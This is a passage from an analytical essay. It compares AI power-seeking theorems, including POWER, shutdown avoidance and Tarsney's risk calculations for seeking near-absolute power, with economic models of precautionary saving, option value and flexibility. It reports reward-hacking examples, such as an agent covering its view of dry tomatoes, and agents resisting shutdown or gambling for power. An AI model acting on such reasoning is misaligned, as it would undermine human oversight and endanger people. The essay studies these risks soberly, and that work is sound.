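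With three or more acts, some become more likely than others. Suppose one act leads to a known world, a second to either of two worlds with equal chances, and a third to any of three worlds with equal chances, and that no two acts share a world. If we draw the agent's desires from a normal distribution, it chooses these acts about 37.5, 32.4 and 30.1 per cent of the time. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, so it is less often high enough to be the best of three. Gallow describes this as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

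Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving one's own desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. The second result supports the power-seeking theorems, but he denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival, resources or power in any ordinary sense.

His worlds also differ from Turner and colleagues' states because they include how an outcome came about, which he argues real agents may care about. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π may dislike any interruption, even one that would let it calculate more digits later. He therefore counts being in room B after going left as a different world from being there after going right. Two different acts then never lead to the same world, so inclusion never applies to a choice between them, and any comparison has to rely on probabilities over goals.

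The near-duplicates problem is especially severe for those probabilities. Two worlds that differ only in the colour of one pebble count as unrelated, so a random agent might love one and hate the other. When readers objected to a draft on similar grounds, Gallow reasonably asked them which distribution he should have used instead. The economists' attributes suggest a distribution in which similar worlds usually get similar values, but someone would still have to say which worlds an unknown agent would find similar.

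### How unequal can the weights be?

The other objection, from Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), is that the theorems are neutral about the designers. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will actually make, and counting relabellings shows at most that they should make some choices. Thorstad's example is the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which moves resources from regions it cares about less to regions it cares about more. If designers put a high weight on the region where people live, the same model predicts that the agent will move resources towards people.

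Turner and colleagues concede that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and they expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only where we have no prior information. They reply to the point about designers that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

We can calculate how much inequality the count can withstand. Suppose that a share s of a goal's relabellings favours keeping options open, and that no relabelling is more than w times as likely as any other. Then the probability that the agent's goal favours keeping options open is at least

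s/(s + w(1 − s)).

For goals that reward a single room in the hall, s is 3/4, so w = 3 is enough to lower the guarantee to one half. If only one relabelling in a million favours dying in Pac-Man, the guarantee is still about 99.9 per cent at w = 1,000. Moderate biases therefore matter little when the count is very lopsided, and I think this is the best defence of counting.

Competent designers, though, would bias the choice of goal more than moderately. Suppose one goal in a million is safe, and designers give the agent that goal nine times out of ten. The safe goal is then about nine million times as likely as each of the others. The number of relabellings is irrelevant here, because the risk depends on how often designers fail, and nobody can find that out by counting them.

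Thorstad's 2026 paper makes the same point about people. He considers someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her, and who values these four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. This doesn't mean a decent person was lucky to avoid a life of crime, because nothing in his upbringing was likely to shuffle his values in this way. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of assignments in which a crime comes out best, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous.

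Thorstad thinks the same is true of an advanced AI system that has learned about morality from reasonably good training. As evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours for research. This suggests that training doesn't produce random values, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the chance.

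His examples of training that went wrong are more informative. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Both agents ended up with goals closely connected to the intended one, not random relabellings of it. That counts against giving every relabelling equal weight, but it isn't wholly reassuring, because the second agent learned to pursue a tool for its own sake.

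Comparisons between menus with nothing in common therefore depend mostly on the assumption that an agent's goal is equally likely to land on any state in the model's list. The structure of the environment determines only a count of states, and this assumption is needed to turn the count into a probability. I think the list is harder to justify than the equal weights. If we know nothing about an agent, we have a reason to treat the items on a list alike, but that doesn't help us decide whether 97 ways of counting sheep are 97 items or one.

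The argument about shutdown may not need the assumption. Tarsney notes that an agent that stays switched on can usually do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as being switched off. Its options then include that outcome along with others, so inclusion applies whatever the agent's goal is likely to be. This works if the agent doesn't distinguish between idling and being off, but an agent that wants to obey an order to shut down does, and for that agent staying on is the worse choice.

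## Is keeping options open the same as precautionary saving?

A person can have good reason to keep her options open and no reason to save more, even though money in the bank keeps options open. Economists have worked out when uncertainty makes people save more, and their answer depends on different assumptions from the theory of menus. The power-seeking theorems are about options, so they do not prove Omohundro's claim that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to gather energy, matter and other resources.

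### Saving for a bad year

Precautionary saving is the extra saving that people do because the future is risky. Leland (1968) studied it in *Saving and Uncertainty* using a two-period model.

A person earns 1 this year and will earn either 0.5 or 1.5 next year, with equal odds. Savings earn no interest, she cares equally about both years, and next year she will spend whatever she has. If she were certain of earning 1 next year, she would save nothing, because she would already be spending 1 in each year.

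Suppose that spending c gives her a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Her marginal utility, the extra utility per unit from spending slightly more, is then 1/c. If she saves nothing, her marginal utility is 1 this year. Next year it will be 2 if she earns 0.5 and 2/3 if she earns 1.5, which averages 4/3. Money is therefore worth more to her next year, on average, and she should move some of it there. Her best amount of saving, s, makes the two sides equal:

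1/(1 − s) = ½ × 1/(0.5 + s) + ½ × 1/(1.5 + s).

This simplifies to s² + s = 1/8, so she saves about 0.112.

Now suppose that spending c gives her a quadratic utility of c − c²/4 instead, so her marginal utility is 1 − c/2. If she saves nothing, her marginal utility is 0.5 this year and either 0.75 or 0.25 next year, which also averages 0.5. She has no reason to move money between the years, so she saves nothing.

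Both versions of this person dislike the risk by similar amounts. With logarithmic utility she would give up 0.134 of next year's average income to be sure of the rest, and with quadratic utility 0.118. Disliking a risk is therefore not enough to make someone save more because of it.

### Why the third derivative decides

The first derivative of a utility function is marginal utility. The second derivative is the rate at which marginal utility changes as spending rises, and it is negative for anyone who dislikes risk. The third derivative shows how that rate itself changes. With quadratic utility the third derivative is zero, so marginal utility falls along a straight line, and a loss of 0.5 raises it as much as a gain of 0.5 lowers it. With logarithmic utility the third derivative is positive, so marginal utility falls more slowly as spending rises. Starting from spending of 1, a loss of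 0.5 raises marginal utility from 1 to 2, while a gain of 0.5 lowers it only to 2/3.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function, one that curves upwards, is at least as high as the function's value at the average. If marginal utility is convex, risk raises its average, which gives people a reason to save.

Miles Kimball (1990), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named this property prudence and measured it by −u‴/u″, where u″ and u‴ are the second and third derivatives of the utility function. The usual measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, is the same ratio with each derivative one order lower.

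To get rid of a small risk, a person would pay roughly half her risk aversion times the variance of the risk. The certain loss of later income that would make her save as much as the risk does is roughly half her prudence times the variance. With logarithmic utility, prudence is 2/c, where c is spending. In the example, average spending next year is 1.112 and the variance is 0.25, so the equivalent loss is about 0.225. Someone certain to earn 0.775 next year would save about 0.112 to even out her spending, the same amount as the person facing the risk.

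In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, Sandmo (1970) considered a person who dislikes risk and will gamble with next year's spending only if the odds are better than fair. He thought it reasonable that she would accept less favourable odds the more she already has to spend next year, and demand more favourable ones the more she is spending now. He proved that anyone like this saves more when later income becomes riskier but its average stays the same.

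If total utility is the sum of the two years' utilities, Sandmo's condition means that risk aversion falls as spending rises. This requires u‴ to be greater than (u″)²/u′, which is positive, so everyone who meets the condition is prudent. The person with quadratic utility does not meet it, because her risk aversion, 1/(2 − c), rises with spending. The richer she gets, the more she would pay to avoid the same bet, which few people would recognise in themselves.

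### When the savings are at risk

Sandmo also explained why Kenneth Boulding and Alfred Marshall, two earlier economists, seemed to disagree about how uncertainty affects saving. Boulding had written that a man with a safe job should save less than a man with an uncertain one. Marshall had blamed the "thriftlessness of early times" on insecurity, since a stronger man might take a peasant's small savings. Boulding's worker faces a risk to his income, and savings protect him from it. Marshall's peasant faces a risk to the savings themselves, so saving more exposes him to a larger loss.

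Suppose a person earns 1 this year and nothing next year, and each unit that she saves will turn into 0.5 or 1.5 units with equal odds. If every unit were certain to stay one unit, she would save half her income. Risk changes this differently for different utility functions, even though all three functions below are prudent:

| Utility of spending c | Saving with no risk | Saving with risky returns |
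|---|---|---|
| 2√c | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ln c | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1/c | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A risky return makes her less willing to expose money to loss, but it also makes her want a larger reserve in case the return is bad. Sandmo showed that the outcome depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. She saves more if it is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The table uses values of 1/2, 1 and 2. Because the effect can go either way, Sandmo warned against testing the theory by comparing employees with farmers and businessmen. Farmers and businessmen do save more and have less regular incomes, but their income next year may depend on how much they save now. An agent whose rivals can seize what it has stored is also closer to Marshall's peasant than to Boulding's worker.

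### Breadth without curvature

Jensen's inequality also explains why a diner who doesn't yet know whether she will want steak or chicken gains from having both on the menu, but here the convex function is the value of the best dish on the menu as a function of her tastes. It is convex because it is the maximum of several straight lines, one for each dish. The convexity comes from being able to choose, so we don't need to assume that the diner is prudent or even that she dislikes risk, and the same is true of POWER.

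The two theories also differ in when the uncertainty must end. The diner's long menu is useful only if she learns her mood before she orders. The saver will spend whatever she has next year, so learning her income earlier in that year would not help her. Her precautionary saving depends on not knowing that income when she decides how much to save. If she knew it by then and could borrow, she would save 0.25 before a bad year and borrow 0.25 before a good one, and on average she would save nothing.

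If the person with quadratic utility saves more, she has a larger menu next year, because she can afford everything she could have afforded with less. As long as she spends less than 2, she meets Kreps's first condition, that a menu is at least as good as any menu inside it. She still doesn't save, because a larger menu next year means a smaller one this year.

### Uncertain wants and the amount saved

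We can reverse the example, so that the person is certain of her income and uncertain of her wants. She earns 1 in both years. Her utility next year will be either 0.5 ln c or 1.5 ln c, with equal odds. If she saves s, her expected utility is

ln(1 − s) + (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5) × ln(1 + s) = ln(1 − s) + ln(1 + s),

which is highest when s = 0. She behaves as if she were certain that the multiplier would be 1. The same happens with any other risk-averse utility function in place of the logarithm, so her prudence makes no difference. If the multipliers were 0.7 and 1.7, she would save about 0.091, but only because they average 1.2. She would save the same amount if she were certain of 1.2.

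The utility functions 0.5 ln c and 1.5 ln c count as one taste state, just as a reward function and its double do. The saver is unsure how strongly she will want to spend next year, but spending is the only thing she could want then.

With a third year, she has a decision to make after she learns her wants. Suppose she starts with 3 and has no further income. In year one she decides how much to spend. At the start of year two she learns whether that year's spending will count for 0.5 or 1.5 times as much as usual. She then divides her remaining money between years two and three. With logarithmic utility, she spends a third of that money in year two if the multiplier is 0.5 and three fifths if it is 1.5.

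If she has 2 left after year one, being able to decide later how to divide it between the remaining two years is worth about 3.3 per cent of it to her. She would rather have 1.94 that she can spend at any time than 2 already divided equally between those years. Yet she saves exactly 2 in year one in both cases. Her uncertain tastes give her a reason to keep her savings in a bank account instead of a bond with fixed payments, but no reason to save more.

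### Tastes that keep changing

The models that follow Kreps usually end after one choice from one menu, whereas someone who saves for many years chooses next year's menu every time she spends. Krishna and Sadowski, in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend his approach to such problems. Each item on a menu is now a pair, made up of something to consume now and a menu for the next period. In its simplest form, the value of a menu x is

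V(x) = Σₛ p(s) × max [U(c, s) + δV(y)], where the maximum is over the pairs (c, y) in x.

Here c is what she consumes now, y is the menu she takes into the next period, s is her present taste state and δ is her discount factor. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a problem in terms of the value of the problems that can follow it. For someone with wealth w and no income, each pair (c, y) means spending c now and keeping w − c for the next period. A change of taste changes how much she values spending now, which she weighs against the value of having more left.

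In the published version, *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (2014), a person's likely tastes depend on a changing state of the world that everyone can observe, such as the weather or a recession. In *Randomly evolving tastes and delayed commitment*, Krishna and Sadowski (2021) let tastes evolve, so present tastes can help predict later ones. They prove that both the discount factor and the process a person thinks her tastes follow can be recovered from her choices. By contrast, Dekel and colleagues could not recover probabilities from choices between menus that a person uses only once.

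Krishna and Sadowski also link the wish to put off commitments to the correlation of tastes over time. Suppose a diner must order tomorrow's dinner and can do so either this morning or after dinner tonight. She gains by waiting only if tonight's mood is a clue to tomorrow's.

POWER does not include any such process. Turner and colleagues draw one reward function and never change it, so even an agent that learns its goal late has no use for spare options once it knows the goal and has nothing else to learn. A person in Krishna and Sadowski's model still has a use for them, because next period she may want something else. Where changing tastes cause some of the volatility in prices, *Preferences with Taste Shock Representations* (2016) predicts a positive correlation between volatility and the extra return on assets that are hard to sell.

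Someone who wants to save more may even have reason to remove options. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models people who expect to learn something about their tastes, which makes a larger set of choices useful, but who also expect to be tempted to spend, which makes a smaller set useful. In this model, the best set of choices to leave open always requires a minimum level of saving, a limit the person would choose for herself in advance.

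### Closing an option before learning

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a piece of wild land when development cannot be undone and nobody yet knows how much preserving the land will be worth. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and called the result the irreversibility effect.

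Suppose a road through a valley would bring a benefit of 0.3 this year and 2 next year. If the valley is still wild next year, keeping it wild will be worth either 0 or 3, with equal odds. Building the road this year gives 2.3. A planner who waits but learns nothing will build next year, because 2 is more than the average of 1.5 from keeping the valley wild. Waiting therefore gives 2, so she should build now.

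If she will learn the valley's worth by next year, waiting gives 2 if it turns out to be worth 0 and 3 if it turns out to be worth 3. The average is 2.5, so she should wait. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of gain quasi-option value, and here it is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. They did not need to assume that the planner dislikes risk, and the planner in this example simply adds up benefits.

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn more. Its guidance applies the idea to land and to investment in equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets.

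Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the planner decided. If she could learn the valley's worth only by starting to build, waiting would still give 2 and she should build now. The prospect of learning can favor using an option over keeping it open when that is the only way to get the information.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of the information to the whole decision. In the valley, learning raises the value of waiting by 0.5 but the planner's best result by only 0.2, from 2.3 to 2.5. The overall gain can never exceed the gain to waiting, because building now is worth the same with or without the information. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions change when the planner can develop any proportion of the land instead of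 all or none.

### Does better information mean more saving?

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, related the value of flexibility to how much a person expects to learn. They used this to explain why people hold liquid assets (money and things easily turned into money) and delay irreversible investments. The three-year saver is an example, because being free to divide the money late is worth 3.3 per cent of it if she learns the multiplier first and nothing if she doesn't.

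*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that valuing flexibility more does not always mean saving more. Epstein compared people who are equally uncertain today and differ only in how much they will learn before their next decision. He counted one source of information as better than another if every decision-maker does at least as well with the first as with the second.

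When an early decision fixes the later one completely, better information can only favour waiting, because it leaves the value of committing unchanged and never lowers the value of waiting.

Epstein's next case is a planner who can pave any part of a piece of farmland now and more of it later, but cannot turn pavement back into farmland. If she expects better information before the later decision, she paves less now. An extra field left unpaved now is worth nothing extra later if she then paves it, and otherwise it is worth what she expects to gain from keeping it. She will choose whichever is worth more, so the field's later worth is a convex function of her beliefs, and better information raises its average. As with the diner, the convexity comes from being able to choose. If two forecasts would both lead her to keep all the remaining farmland, a single vaguer forecast that combines them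 would be just as useful for the present decision.

There is no such definite answer for saving, although spending money is also irreversible. Epstein's general theorem concerns how the value of a small increase in today's choice depends on later beliefs. Better information raises today's choice if this function is convex, and lowers it if the function is concave, meaning that it curves downwards. If the function is neither, better information can raise or lower today's choice.

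To apply the theorem to the three-year saver, let m be the multiplier she expects for year two when she divides her money. It is 1 if she has learned nothing by then, and 0.5 or 1.5 if she has learned the multiplier.

| Utility of spending c | Worth of an extra unit saved, in proportion to | Saved if she learns nothing in time | Saved if she learns the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√c | √(1 + m²), convex | 2 | 2.042 |
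| ln c | 1 + m, straight | 2 | 2 |
| −1/c | (1 + √m)², concave | 2 | 1.994 |

The differences are small but go in opposite directions. With any of these utility functions, she would pay to learn the multiplier before dividing her money. With −1/c, knowing the multiplier lets her use the money so much better that she saves slightly less and spends more in year one.

*The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* finds that both Epstein's theorem and the irreversibility effect, in which better information favours the reversible choice, apply more widely than economists had thought. But the effect fails when people are unwilling to move spending between years. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 2, 1 and 1/2 for the three functions in the table. The saver with the lowest value saves less.

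### Moves that an agent can undo

If the planner could remove the road next year for free, she would have no reason to wait. Building now would give 0.3 this year, and next year she could still choose between the road and the wild valley, so the total would be 0.3 + 2.5 = 2.8.

The same reasoning explains Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues, which limits the difference in POWER between two states that the agent can move between in one step in either direction. Suppose the agent is in state s and would be better off in s′. It can step to s′ and then do whatever it would have done from there. For a given reward function, write W(s) for the best average reward per visit from the next step on. Then

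W(s) ≥ (1 − γ)R(s′) + γW(s′),

which we can rearrange as

W(s′) − W(s) ≤ (1 − γ) × [W(s′) − R(s′)].

The bracket is at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Since the inequality holds for each reward function, it also holds on average over reward functions, which gives the bound for POWER. The same argument, using the step from s′ to s, proves the other direction.

By the same argument, if the agent needs k steps to reach s′, the POWER of s can be lower than that of s′ by at most 1 − γᵏ times the range of rewards. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 0.10 for ten steps and about 0.63 for a hundred. A reversible mistake that takes a hundred steps to undo can therefore greatly reduce the POWER of a fairly patient agent.

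Patience makes the loss from a one-step detour small only as a share of the agent's total future reward. The loss itself can still be as large as one step's reward. A planner who looks two years ahead can't treat one year's loss as negligible, which is why economists count it.

Resources differ from positions because an agent that has used some up usually can't get them back in one step. Someone who saves 1 a year and spends a reserve of 10 needs ten years to replace it. The proposition therefore doesn't show that a patient agent can spend freely, even if its income would eventually replace what it spends.

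The theorems also give no general reason for precautionary saving. Any curvature would have to come from the reward function, and relabelling the states rearranges the rewards. If an agent spends 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in three states, and its reward in each is the logarithm of its spending, relabelling gives six reward functions, only one of which rises with spending. Economists who study saving assume that everyone prefers more to less, and they could not derive precautionary saving without that assumption.

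A power-seeking theorem can still favour the path with more resources if those resources let the agent reach more outcomes. Whether they do depends on the environment, not on the agent's uncertainty. The table lists the assumptions behind each result.

| | Precautionary saving | Menus | Irreversible development | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of uncertainty | Later income | The person's own later tastes | The later worth of what development would destroy | An observer's ignorance of the agent's goal, which the agent knows |
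| When it is resolved | After the person decides how much to save | Between choosing a menu and choosing from it | Before the later decision, whatever the planner does first | Before the agent's first action, for the agent; possibly never, for the observer |
| Curvature | Marginal utility must be convex | No assumption | No assumption, if the decision is all or nothing | No assumption; rewards add up over time |
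| Reversibility | The person can't get back what she spends | The person can't add items after she has chosen the menu | The planner can preserve now and develop later, but not the reverse | Any environment, but moves that the agent can quickly undo change POWER little if it is patient |
| Patience | Affects how much the person saves, but risk raises saving at any discount factor above 0 | None needed when one menu contains the other at no cost | Discounting next year's benefits makes waiting less attractive | Any discount factor when the options match exactly in timing; otherwise long-run average reward |

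## Which costs of keeping options open do the theorems leave out?

An agent that turns right in the hall loses room A and nothing else. People usually give up more to keep their options open. A saver spends less this year, a student may lose the deposit that holds a college place, and a family with a spare bedroom heats it all winter. The table lists the holding costs that economists include in their models, with an example of each in the hall.

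| Cost | Example in the hall | Do the theorems include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost alternatives | Going right rules out room A | Yes |
| Delay, for an impatient agent | The right corridor is longer | Yes, except in the results about average reward |
| Less to enjoy now | The agent has to leave a comfortable hall | Only for goals that happen to reward the hall |
| One-off price | There is a toll in the right corridor | No |
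| Upkeep | The rooms on the right charge rent at every step | No |
| Worse performance in any one use | The agent can use each room on the right only part of the time | The model can describe it, but the theorems then rarely apply |
| Opposition | A guard may stop the agent | Only as a fixed chance of failure, and the theorems then rarely apply |

### Lost alternatives and delay

A paper in *L.S.E. Essays on Cost* describes costs as "displaced alternatives", so the cost of a thing is whatever someone has to give up to get it. In this broad sense, every holding cost is a lost alternative. Turner and colleagues' model includes the alternatives that are other states. An agent that wants room A counts the full loss of that room when comparing the corridors, so it goes left.

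The model can also include spending money, if the spending limits which rooms the agent can reach. Suppose the agent starts with 2 coins, the right corridor costs 1 coin and the door to room D costs 2. After paying for the corridor, the agent has 1 coin left and can enter only B and C. The theorems then correctly compare two rooms with one, instead of three with one. They leave out a toll that the agent would rather not pay but that doesn't limit which rooms it can reach.

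The visit distributions already include the effect of delay, because delay lowers the number of discounted visits to a room. For an agent with little time, delay can determine whether keeping options open is worthwhile. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, gives the example of an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but it could take too long to be useful.

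### Why a toll drops out

Suppose that any agent that walks down the right corridor loses an amount c there, whatever its goal. POWER leaves out the reward of the state the agent is in, so when we compare the corridors by POWER, we ignore whatever the agent gains or loses in the corridors themselves. With uniform rewards for the rooms, the right corridor has a POWER of 3/4 whether c is 0 or 1,000.

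The toll also has no effect in the results about average reward. Over T steps, a toll of 1,000 lowers the average by 1,000/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. An average-optimal agent would accept the toll to reach a room that is better by 0.01 per step. Turner and colleagues write that at γ = 1 optimal policies "ignore transient reward", so the agent's losses on the way to its final room don't matter either.

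Upkeep never stops, so it lowers the long-run average reward, but relabelling removes it from the count of goals. Suppose each room's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the rooms on the right also charge a rent of 0.5 per step while room A is free. Going right is then optimal for only about 27 per cent of goals.

The theorems still apply to this distribution of goals, but they compare it with its relabellings. Relabelling only the rooms gives four versions, one for each room that could be the free one. In three of the four, where B, C or D is free, going right is optimal for about 91 per cent of goals. The average across all four is exactly 75 per cent, the same as if no room charged rent. But we know that A is the free room, and in that version most agents go left.

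The proof fails for the same reason if we apply it only to the real building. It pairs each goal that favours the left with the goal we get by swapping rooms A and B. The swap also moves the rent, so the partner is the goal of an agent that pays rent in A and has B for free. No agent in this building has such a goal, so we can't use the pairing to work out how many of the building's agents go right. Any cost that falls on the same state under every goal breaks the symmetry like this.

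Tarsney faces the same issue with agents that dislike seeking power itself. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking for its own sake as to be averse to it. The two possibilities then roughly balance. They wouldn't balance if designers gave every agent the aversion, or if police and rivals punished every agent that sought power.

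### What is another option worth?

We can see how much these costs matter by adding them back. Suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the corridors carry no reward apart from the toll.

An agent that can choose the best of n rooms gets n/(n + 1) per step on average. The chance that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the chance that the best one is above x is 1 − xⁿ. The average is the integral of this chance over x from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

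Take an unsettled-goal agent that learns what it wants at the end of the corridor. The three rooms on the right are worth 3/4 per step to it and room A is worth 1/2. The difference of 0.25 starts one step after it pays the toll and continues forever, so the agent should go right if

c < 0.25 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.25γ/(1 − γ).

The highest toll worth accepting is 0.25 at γ = 0.5, 2.25 at γ = 0.9 and 24.75 at γ = 0.99. A toll of 1 therefore deters the agent with γ = 0.5 but not the other two.

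Upkeep limits even a perfectly patient agent. Suppose a person's tastes change at every step, as in Krishna and Sadowski's models, and she can move freely between the rooms she rents. Each room costs her 0.01 per step. The nth room raises the average reward by

n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1)).

The ninth room adds 1/90, or about 0.011, and the tenth would add 1/110, or about 0.009, which is less than its rent of 0.01. She therefore stops at nine rooms, which leave her 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 per step after rent. Cutting the rent to a quarter only about doubles the number of rooms, to 19.

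She would keep more rooms if she expected her tastes to settle. If she were to learn her taste for good one step from now, she could give up the spare rooms then, so she would pay rent on each only once. At γ = 0.9, she should hold 29 rooms for that step.

### Agents that already know what they want

An agent that knows its goal doesn't need the spare rooms, so we ask what share of goals favour the side with more rooms. Suppose there are nine rooms on the right, and living there costs k more per step than living in room A. An agent goes right if its best room there beats room A by more than k.

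Let M be the reward of the best room on the right. Room A's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is below M − k is M − k, as long as that is positive. M averages 0.9, so the share of goals that favour the right is very close to 0.9 − k for the charges that matter here. The exact share is 0.9 − k + k¹⁰/10.

| Charge per step | 3 rooms on the right | 9 rooms on the right | 999 rooms on the right |
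|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 40% | 50% |

With nine rooms, the right loses its majority when the charge reaches about 0.4. Adding rooms helps less and less, because the right's share of goals can't rise above 1 − k. Once the charge is 0.5, the right can't have a majority of goals, however many rooms it has. Very lopsided counts protect the majority well against moderately unequal weights on goals, but not against a charge this large.

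The unsettled-goal agent also gives up on the nine rooms at a charge of 0.4, since they are worth 0.9 to it and room A is worth 0.5. The two thresholds match because we chose uniform rewards. The unsettled-goal agent accepts any charge up to 0.4 to reach the nine rooms, while the known-goal agents give up on them one by one as the charge rises from zero.

Other distributions of goals give very different answers. Suppose each agent values one of the ten rooms at 1 and the rest at 0. The nine agents whose favourite room is on the right then still go right under any charge below 1. Suppose instead that each agent dislikes one room and is equally happy with the other nine. Without a charge, going right is optimal for all of them. With a charge of 0.001, the nine agents whose disliked room is on the right go left, because room A suits them perfectly and has no charge. Only the agent that dislikes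 room A still goes right.

All these charges are measured in units of the gap between an agent's worst and best possible rewards. The theorems don't need a unit, because optimal policies don't depend on the scale of the rewards. But if we multiplied an agent's rewards by 10, the same charge would fall from 0.4 of the gap to 0.04. To add costs to the theorems, we need to know how much each agent cares about its goal compared with the cost.

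### Flexible factories

The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1939 that a flexible factory usually does each job less well than a specialised one. A factory built for exactly 100 units a week can make those units more cheaply than one that has to run tolerably at anything from 50 to 200, so an owner who chooses the flexible factory accepts higher costs at the output she expects most often.

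The same holds for a factory that can switch between products. Suppose a specialised factory makes only tractors, while a flexible one can make tractors or bicycles but spends one week in ten changing its tools, so it makes 90 per cent as much of either. Suppose also that the value of a full week's production of each product is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An owner who doesn't yet know these values expects 1/2 a week from the specialised factory and 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 from the flexible one. She should build the flexible factory as long as its output is more than 75 per cent of the specialised factory's.

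Owners who already know the two values choose differently. Those who value tractors more all want the tractor factory, because it makes more tractors than the flexible one. Some who value bicycles slightly more want it too. Only 45 per cent choose the flexible factory, and the share would be only 49.5 per cent if the flexible factory ran at 99 per cent of full speed.

If the flexible factory is as fast as the tractor factory, it can do everything the tractor factory can, so no owner would be worse off with it. This is Kreps's first condition again. This result needs no assumption about how likely each goal is, but a small cost weakens it more than the others. Half of the owners gain nothing from the extra product, so any charge for it would make them refuse the flexible factory.

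In Turner and colleagues' model, we can describe the flexible factory as being in the "making tractors" state nine weeks out of ten. Its options then include no copy of full-time tractor production, so the theorems don't apply and therefore don't predict that owners will choose the flexible factory.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do account for the resources an agent may have to spend to gain more. As Tarsney describes their model, the world consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources between them. What it allocates at one step generates new resources at the next.

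These theorems cover only "cheap lunches", so they leave out any outlay that the agent never recovers. If an agent has to spend 100 units of resources to seize a region that will yield only 80, the theorems do not imply that it should. Such a model could represent opposition as a larger outlay or a smaller yield, and enough opposition would turn a net gain into a net loss.

An impatient agent may be better off not investing resources, even if it would eventually recover them. Suppose solar panels take 100 units of energy to build and then produce 10 units a year forever, so they return the energy used to build them in ten years. An agent that only wants energy to use, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year, values the output at 10 × 9 = 90 units and shouldn't build them. With γ = 0.95, it values the output at 190 units and should. The break-even point is γ = 10/11, or about 0.91.

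### How much risk is power worth?

Tarsney asks when an agent would accept a cost or a risk to gain power, a question most of the theorems leave aside. In his example, an agent can either take a weaker position for certain or gamble. The gamble leads to a stronger position with probability 1 − p and to an outcome the agent dislikes with probability p.

Whether an agent will gamble for the stronger position depends on which of Tarsney's definitions of power that position satisfies. Under interiority, every agent with any preferences will gamble when p is small enough. Under inclusion, only some agents will, because the others have no use for the extra lotteries. No agent would take a risk to get the weaker position, but many, such as the owners who want tractors, would not take one to get the stronger position either.

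He admits that both cases are rare, because nearly every real choice rules out something that another choice would have kept open. He defends them as idealisations, like the theorem that free information never harms a rational agent, which is useful even though information is almost never free. He also quotes Gallow's complaint that if power means being able to pursue your ends without costs, it is true by definition that more power is worth having.

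He thinks costs matter least when the prize is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. We can work out how much risk it would justify in a small case. Suppose there are three outcomes, which the agent values at 0, m and 1, with m somewhere between 0 and 1. If it does nothing, each outcome has a probability of 1/3, which is worth (1 + m)/3. If it gambles and wins, it can have its favourite, and if it loses, it gets the outcome it likes least. It should gamble if

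1 − p > (1 + m)/3.

An agent with m = 0 should accept any risk of the worst outcome below 2/3, and one with m = 1 any risk below 1/3, so every agent in this example would accept a 30 per cent risk. If the winner had slightly less than absolute power, and could give its favourite outcome a probability of only 98 per cent, with 1 per cent for each of the others, the two limits would fall only to about 66 and 33 per cent.

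An agent that already has some power should accept less risk. Suppose it could rule out its least favourite outcome without gambling, leaving the other two equally likely. That option is worth (1 + m)/2, so the largest risk it should accept falls to (1 − m)/2. The agent with m = 0 now accepts risks only up to 1/2, and the agent with m = 1 accepts none, because it is already certain to get one of its two favourite outcomes.

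Tarsney expects large sacrifices or risks to be acceptable mainly to agents that could get near-absolute power and would otherwise have little. In a world like ours, seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out some things people want, such as a quiet private life. This is partly why he expects instrumental convergence to predict less in such a world. He leaves open what he considers the most interesting calculation, the probability that an agent would seek power when it has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed. Any particular assumption about the agent's goals or how much it would lose is hard to justify.

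### Opposition from others

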